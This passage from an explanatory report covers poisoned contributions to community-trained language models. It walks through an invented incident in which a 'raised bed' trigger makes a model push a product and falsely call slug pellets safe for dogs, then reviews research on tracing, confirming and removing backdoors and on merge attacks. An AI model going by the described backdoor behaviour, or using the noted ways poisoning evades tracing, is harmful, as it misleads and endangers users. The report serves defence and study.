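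The measure distinguished ordinary skills from changes that remove refusals, but only when the removal used the same recipe as the reference copy. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't repair damage in other directions or strengthen a model that was easy to attack from the start. The method is most useful for deciding which contributions to test most thoroughly.

Finally, a project can use safety examples to choose the merge weights, as Hammoud and co-workers proposed. Their method uses a model to generate the examples, then searches for merge weights that preserve both skills and refusals. With five possible weights for each of eight contributors, there are 390,625 combinations, so a program has to search for a good one instead of trying them all, and it has to repeat the search for every merge.

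Zhe and colleagues tested this defence against a strong attack designed for merged models. The defence lowered the attack success rate from 65.8% to 63.2% for Llama 2, from 68.2% to 66.4% for Llama 3 and from 77.6% to 73.6% for Qwen. This was a much harder test than that of Hammoud and co-workers, who measured safety with fixed requests. The method may still prevent ordinary damage from merging, but a maintainer shouldn't count on it to stop a determined attacker.

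### Many merges in a row

A community project would merge repeatedly, but no study appears to have measured refusals over a long series of merges. *ColD Fusion* covers 30 rounds of merging but measures only accuracy. On datasets that the contributors had not trained on, accuracy levelled off around the tenth round and then fell slightly, possibly because the simulated contributors kept returning to the same limited pool of data.

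A simple calculation shows what such a study should look for. Suppose each contributor's training shifts the strength of the model's refusals a little, and that these shifts add up. If the shifts are random, with a standard deviation of s and no preferred direction, the average of eight contributors has a standard deviation of s/√8. After 30 rounds, the total shift has a standard deviation of

s · √(30/8) ≈ 1.9s

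which is less than twice the typical effect of one contributor. But if every contributor weakens refusals by the same amount d, averaging gives no protection, and the loss after 30 rounds is 30d.

Evidence from sequential fine-tuning suggests that shared damage is a real possibility. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, Llama became less safe when it was trained first on any of the three ordinary tasks. But Zhe and colleagues' gentler fine-tuning left refusals almost intact, so d might be very small if contributors agreed to train gently.

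A university laboratory could afford to run the missing experiment. Thirty rounds with eight contributors would require 240 training runs. Zhe and colleagues report that each run takes 45 minutes on eight processors, so the training would take 1,440 processor-hours. Testing refusals after every round would add to that total.

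## Finding and removing a bad contribution after release

Some bad contributions will pass every check and test, and users will be the first to notice them. Suppose that on 9 June a user writes to the invented project that accepted the potato guide. The user had asked version 2.4 of the project's model how to keep slugs out of a raised bed. The model recommended a brand of slug pellets, here called Limarid. It also said that slug pellets are harmless to dogs, which is false because some can kill them.

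### Reproducing the fault

The maintainers first ask for the exact question, the settings and the hash of the model file, because the user may have a copy that somebody else altered. They then ask their own signed copy the same question 50 times, because its answers vary. It recommends Limarid in 46 of the 50 answers. It never recommends Limarid when they replace "raised bed" with "vegetable patch", so "raised bed" appears to be a trigger.

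Reproducing the fault also protects honest contributors. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beware What You Autocomplete* that an attacker could invent a report to mislead an investigation. If the model's answer in a report were forged, the maintainers would not get the same answer when they ran the signed model.

Version 2.3 passes the same 50 trials, which suggests the cause is among the 64 contributions that were new in 2.4, but older contributions could still be responsible. A model that gave the bad answer 6% of the time would still pass all 50 trials about once in 20 attempts, and the *SilentCall* experiments showed that a backdoor can be weak in one build and strong in the next.

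On the same day, the maintainers cancel the next retraining round, which would have replayed the bad examples. They replace 2.4 with 2.3 on the download page and post a short warning, because dogs are at risk whatever the cause turns out to be. They keep a private copy of 2.4 and its training data for the investigation.

### Searching the records and the text

A subject search of the provenance records takes minutes and shows that three of the 64 new contributions concern gardening or pets. The search works even though the teacher model rewords the contributions, because each synthetic example carries its source contribution's label. But it works only if the fault and its cause share a subject. Training on insecure code can make a model behave badly far outside programming, and a search for the subject of the bad answer wouldn't find that code.

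The next step is to search the training text for phrases from the answer. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's open models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes an index that sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it, so any phrase can be found quickly. The tool finds the longest word-for-word matches with the answer, keeps those with the rarest words, and ranks the documents that contain them. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer. A language model rated the relevance of the top document at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

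LAB's 1.2 million examples would be a tiny collection by comparison, so cost is no obstacle. But exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. It did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below another method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. Each changed name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents shared.

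The maintainers should therefore search the synthetic examples as well as the original submissions, since the model trained on the synthetic ones and is more likely to repeat their wording. They can also use BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. In the incident, a search for "Limarid" finds 391 of the 522 examples generated from S-0877, a skill for writing friendly garden-centre replies. The other 131 use phrases like "the pellets we stock", but the maintainers can find them by the label they share with the 391.

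Liu and colleagues point out that a match doesn't prove that a document caused the answer. An honest contribution warning dog owners about Limarid would also have appeared in the search.

### Estimating which examples shaped the answer

Influence methods try to measure cause more directly. They estimate how the model's answer would change if one example had been missing from the training data. The usual formula is

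I = g_answerᵀ · H⁻¹ · g_example

where g_answer and g_example are the gradients of the loss on the answer and on the training example, and H describes how the loss curves as the parameters change. Suppose a model has two parameters and we ignore H. If the answer's gradient is (2, 1), an example with gradient (1, 1) scores 2 + 1 = 3, so training on it made the answer more likely. An example with gradient (−1, 1) scores −1 and made it slightly less likely.

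The arithmetic is simple, but a real model has billions of parameters, and H is far too large to compute exactly. Researchers have made the approximations much more efficient. Reddy and colleagues processed all of Tulu 3, nearly a million examples, in about an hour on eight H100s. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) stored compressed gradients for 3.8 million fine-tuning examples of a 70-billion-parameter model in 334 gibibytes. After that one-time preparation, they could score all the examples against 1,000 answers in under four minutes.

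Accuracy has improved less. On a small task with 1,024 training examples, Li and colleagues removed 50 examples one at a time and retrained the model to measure the real effects. The correlation between the estimated and real effects was about 0.40, where 1 would be perfect.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that taught a certain fact or point of grammar, then checked whether influence methods picked out those sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but often lacked the fact or grammar in question. In the slug incident, the top of the list might therefore contain a lot of harmless gardening advice.

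The most useful test for a LAB-style project has many documents that state the same fact in different words. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. An influence method called EK-FAC found 70% of the correct documents when each fact appeared in one document, but 45% when each appeared in 50 reworded documents. Another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to under 10%. BM25, a keyword search method, remained strong in both cases because the facts contained distinctive words.

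Part of the problem is that only a few words in each document state the fact, and the methods average over all the words. The usual training loss makes this worse because it multiplies the signal from each word by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the signal from the most important word shrinks to a hundredth. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. The share of correct documents they found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the simplest method's share rose from 1% to 100%. Real contributions are messier than the invented facts in these tests, but the change is easy enough to be worth trying.

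Influence methods should have their greatest advantage when the text shows no trace of the fault. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using lists of numbers that transmit a teacher model's preference for an animal. They ranked the lists by influence, then trained separate models on the top and bottom tenths. With EK-FAC, they found no detectable difference between the models trained on the two tenths in three of the nine combinations of model and animal. Scoring single tokens instead of whole lists worked better, but success still varied, and they couldn't explain why.

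A project with good labels could improve on all these results by averaging the scores of every example from the same contribution. Reddy and colleagues compared insecure code with closely matched secure code in two models that had become misaligned. When they paired examples at random, the insecure one scored higher 60.4% of the time in one model and 86.5% in the other. A 60.4% rate is nearly useless for judging a single example. But if the scores follow a bell curve and their errors are independent, averaging 500 examples from each group would separate the two groups almost perfectly. The real gain would be smaller because examples from one seed resemble each other, and nobody seems to have tested this kind of averaging.

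Simple methods remain competitive. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *DATE-LM* that no attribution method was best at every task they tried. It makes sense to start with the labels and a word search, and to compute influence scores only if those find nothing.

### Research on tracing poison

Poison traceback is the study of how to trace a bad output to the poisoned training examples that caused it. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduced the problem for image and malware classifiers. Its system groups training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, tests whether the bad output depends on each group, and rules out the groups that don't matter. At least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples.

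Those rates do not hold for language models that write code. Gao and colleagues ran the same system on backdoored code models, and it missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned examples. Their own system, CodeTracer, missed at most 3% across eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw.

CodeTracer uses a language model to describe what is unsafe about the reported output. It then retrieves the 500 training examples with the most similar code and has the language model judge whether each one does the same unsafe thing. Tracing one output took 47 seconds and cost $0.33. When the researchers left the traced examples out of training, the attack success rate was 3% or lower.

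CodeTracer's false-alarm rate was close to zero, but in one test it flagged 40 of 80,000 clean examples and about 20 poisoned ones, so about two out of three flags were wrong. A maintainer who banned everyone whose examples were flagged would mostly be banning honest people. Reading all 60 or so examples takes less than an hour, though, so a maintainer can check them first.

CodeTracer should work fairly well on synthetic examples, because it compares what the code does rather than how the author wrote it. It needs the bad behaviour to be visible in the training example, so it would probably fail on the lists of numbers.

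Contributed weights need a different approach. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to trace a bad output to the participants who sent harmful updates. Such methods generally need the original updates, so a project that merges weights should keep every contributor's file.

### Confirming the cause

The evidence against S-0877 is strong, but the maintainers still have to test it. They go back to version 2.3 and repeat the last retraining round with the other 63 contributions. Limarid never appears in the new build's answers, but 17 of 50 answers still describe slug pellets as harmless to dogs.

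A second contribution must be involved. The maintainers search again, this time for dogs and pellets, and find S-0891, a set of pet-care answers from a different account. It repeats the false claim without naming a brand. Shan and colleagues explain that poisoning is hard to trace because it usually depends on a group of examples, each of which contributes little.

Without either contribution, the fault doesn't appear in 500 trials, so the true rate is probably below 0.6%. When the maintainers add only these two contributions to version 2.3, the fault returns. They repeat both builds with two more training seeds. That would be far too few seeds to detect a small change in safety, but a fall from 46 in 50 to none is easy to see. If the records and searches had turned up no suspect contributions, the maintainers would have needed a halving search.

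### Why deleting the file is not enough

Deleting S-0877 from the repository does not change version 2.4. Training on the file has already changed the model's parameters, and the model doesn't retrieve its training data when it answers a question.

Systems that look up documents each time they answer are much easier to repair. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports more than 97.4% accuracy in identifying poisoned texts in such a system's database. Once the project deletes those texts, the system can't retrieve them again. A project could also keep facts that change often in such a database instead of training the model on them.

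Before training the next release, the maintainers still have to delete the two submissions, all the synthetic examples generated from them, and any copies in the replay collection. If they miss the copies, the model will learn the same false claim again in the next round. They should also check whether anyone used version 2.4 as a teacher model, because its answers may have spread the claim to other data.

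### Ways to remove the behaviour

The quickest remedy is to return to an earlier release, as the maintainers did on the first day. This needs no training, but it removes the 62 good contributions along with the two bad ones and brings back any fault that release 2.4 had corrected.

Retraining without the bad data is the most dependable remedy. The slug project has to repeat only the latest round, because that is when the two contributions entered. If they had entered earlier, it would have to repeat that round and every later one, or rebuild from the base model.

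*Machine Unlearning* (2019) proposes SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, Aggregated), a training method that limits how much a project has to retrain to remove a bad item. It divides the data into separate shards and trains one model on each. The models never exchange updates, and the system combines their answers. With 20 equal shards, removing one item means retraining one model, or about a twentieth of the total work. SISA also saves each model at several stages of training, so the project can restart from the last stage before the bad item was used.

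The saving disappears if a contribution's synthetic examples are in different shards. If a program assigned examples to the 20 shards at random, 20 examples would land in about 13 of them on average, and the 522 from S-0877 would almost certainly reach all 20. A project would therefore have to keep each contribution in a single shard. Even then, S-0877 and S-0891 might be in different shards. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) makes the related point that simultaneous requests affecting several shards take a lot of computation.

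SISA also suits language models poorly. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) notes that SISA combines its models' answers by majority vote because it was designed for classification. Twenty language models will rarely write the same paragraph. A project could instead average their predictions for each next word, but it would have to run all 20 models for every answer, and at 14 gigabytes each they would take up 280 gigabytes. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, and *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) warns that accuracy can suffer on complex tasks.

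Machine unlearning in the narrower sense tries to change the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the bad data. This could take a few minutes instead of a full build, but the evidence on poisoned data is discouraging. *Position* (2026) summarises tests by Pawelczyk and others in which existing methods often failed to remove the poisoned behaviour, even when given the exact list of poisoned examples. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes what seem to be the same tests and adds that models retrained on clean data did not show the backdoor. In experiments on image classifiers, *MUBox* (2025) found that success depended heavily on the type of attack.

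Behaviour that seems to have gone can also return. Weckbecker and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount of hostile fine-tuning restored capabilities that unlearning or safety training had suppressed, and another in which filtering the training data was much more durable. A community model gets further training every round, and one of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models regained some of its lost refusals after a round of ordinary programming examples. An unlearned backdoor might return the same way, so unlearning is best used as a stopgap until the project can retrain.

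### A model with removable parts

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this difficulty by keeping each data owner's contribution in a separate part of the model. It starts with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public text. Each owner receives a copy and adds an expert, a block of parameters that processes some of the words. The owner trains only the expert and a short list of numbers describing what the expert is good at. The public part stays frozen, so experts trained separately all learn to work with the same public part.

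The project then combines all the experts into one model. A component called the router compares each word with the experts' descriptions and chooses which experts to use. The full version has eight experts, including the public one, and uses four at a time. To remove an owner's data, the project deletes that owner's expert and its description. This requires no retraining, although a project that fine-tuned the router after assembling the model might want to repeat that short step.

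Shi and colleagues tested this by removing the expert trained on news. The model became worse at writing news, while its results on unrelated tasks stayed largely the same. The public model alone was already fairly good at news writing, scoring 76.0 compared with 80.7 for the complete model. Removing the mathematics expert would presumably hurt more, since the public model scored only 8.2 on mathematics and the complete model 48.5.

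The design suits a hospital or a publisher better than a volunteer who contributes five questions. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens, so a project can't give every small skill its own expert. It could give each subject one, but removing the gardening expert would then also delete every good gardening contribution. The tests measured the model's ability but not its refusals, and none included a poisoned expert.

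If a project combines contributions by merging weights and has kept each contributor's file, it can remove a bad contribution by merging the others again. This stops working once later contributors have started training from the merged model, because their changes build on the bad contribution.

The table applies these remedies to the slug incident, assuming 1.3 million training examples in all and about 520 from each contribution.

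| Remedy | Examples to retrain on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return to version 2.3 | None | Loses 62 good contributions |
| Repeat the last round without the two | About 32,000, plus replay | Works only if the bad data entered in that round |
| Rebuild from the base model | About 1.3 million | Takes the most computing time |
| Retrain SISA shards | 65,000, or 130,000 if the two are in different shards | Twenty models have to run for every answer |
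| Unlearning | A small number | The behaviour may remain or return |
| Remove a FlexOlmo-style expert | None | Loses everything else in that expert |

The maintainers repeat the last round. Before releasing the result as version 2.5, they rerun the full set of ability and safety tests, because a new build can have new faults. They also add the slug questions to the permanent tests so a later contribution can't bring the false claim back unnoticed.

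### Copies that nobody can recall

Version 2.4 was available for three weeks. Anyone who downloaded it has a complete copy that works without a connection to the project, so the maintainers cannot change or delete it. Users whose software automatically fetches the newest release will receive the correction, but those who pinned version 2.4 to avoid unexpected changes will keep the fault until they change the pin.

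Other people may also have built on 2.4. A compressed copy will probably give the same bad answer. A fine-tuned copy might too, because training on clean data doesn't always weaken a backdoor much. The maintainers can search Hugging Face for public derivatives and write to their owners, who have to do the repairs themselves. Private derivatives are impossible to count.

This makes the public notice the only remedy that can reach most of the remaining copies. It should let a user work out within a minute whether they have the faulty model and what to do about it. For the slug incident, it might read:

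> Version 2.4, released on 18 May (file hash 7be2f0…), sometimes produces the false claim that slug pellets are harmless to dogs. Some pellets can kill a dog. The claim appears most often in answers about raised beds. We ask everyone to stop using 2.4 and install 2.5 (file hash c19d44…). If you have compressed, fine-tuned or merged 2.4, your model may have the same fault. We recommend rebuilding it from 2.5, or at least testing it with the 20 questions on this page. We traced the fault to two contributions, S-0877 and S-0891, and removed both. We do not know whether anyone intended it. The claim did not appear in 500 trials of version 2.5, but that result still allows for a rate of up to about 0.6% in similar answers. We would like to hear from you if you see it.

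The maintainers should leave the notice on the old download page, where people who search for version 2.4 will find it, and keep the hash there even after they delete the file.

Whether to publish the trigger is a harder decision. Here, publishing it helps users test their copies and gives an attacker almost nothing. But if the trigger made an agent run harmful commands, publishing it would let strangers attack everyone who hadn't yet updated. In that case, the maintainers could describe the behaviour immediately, send the trigger privately to people with known derivatives, and publish it a few weeks after the corrected release.

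The notice identifies the contributions by number and leaves out the account names, because the two contributors may have copied the claim from the same bad website, or somebody may have stolen their accounts. The maintainers can suspend both accounts while they ask the contributors what happened, and correct the notice if the answers contradict it.
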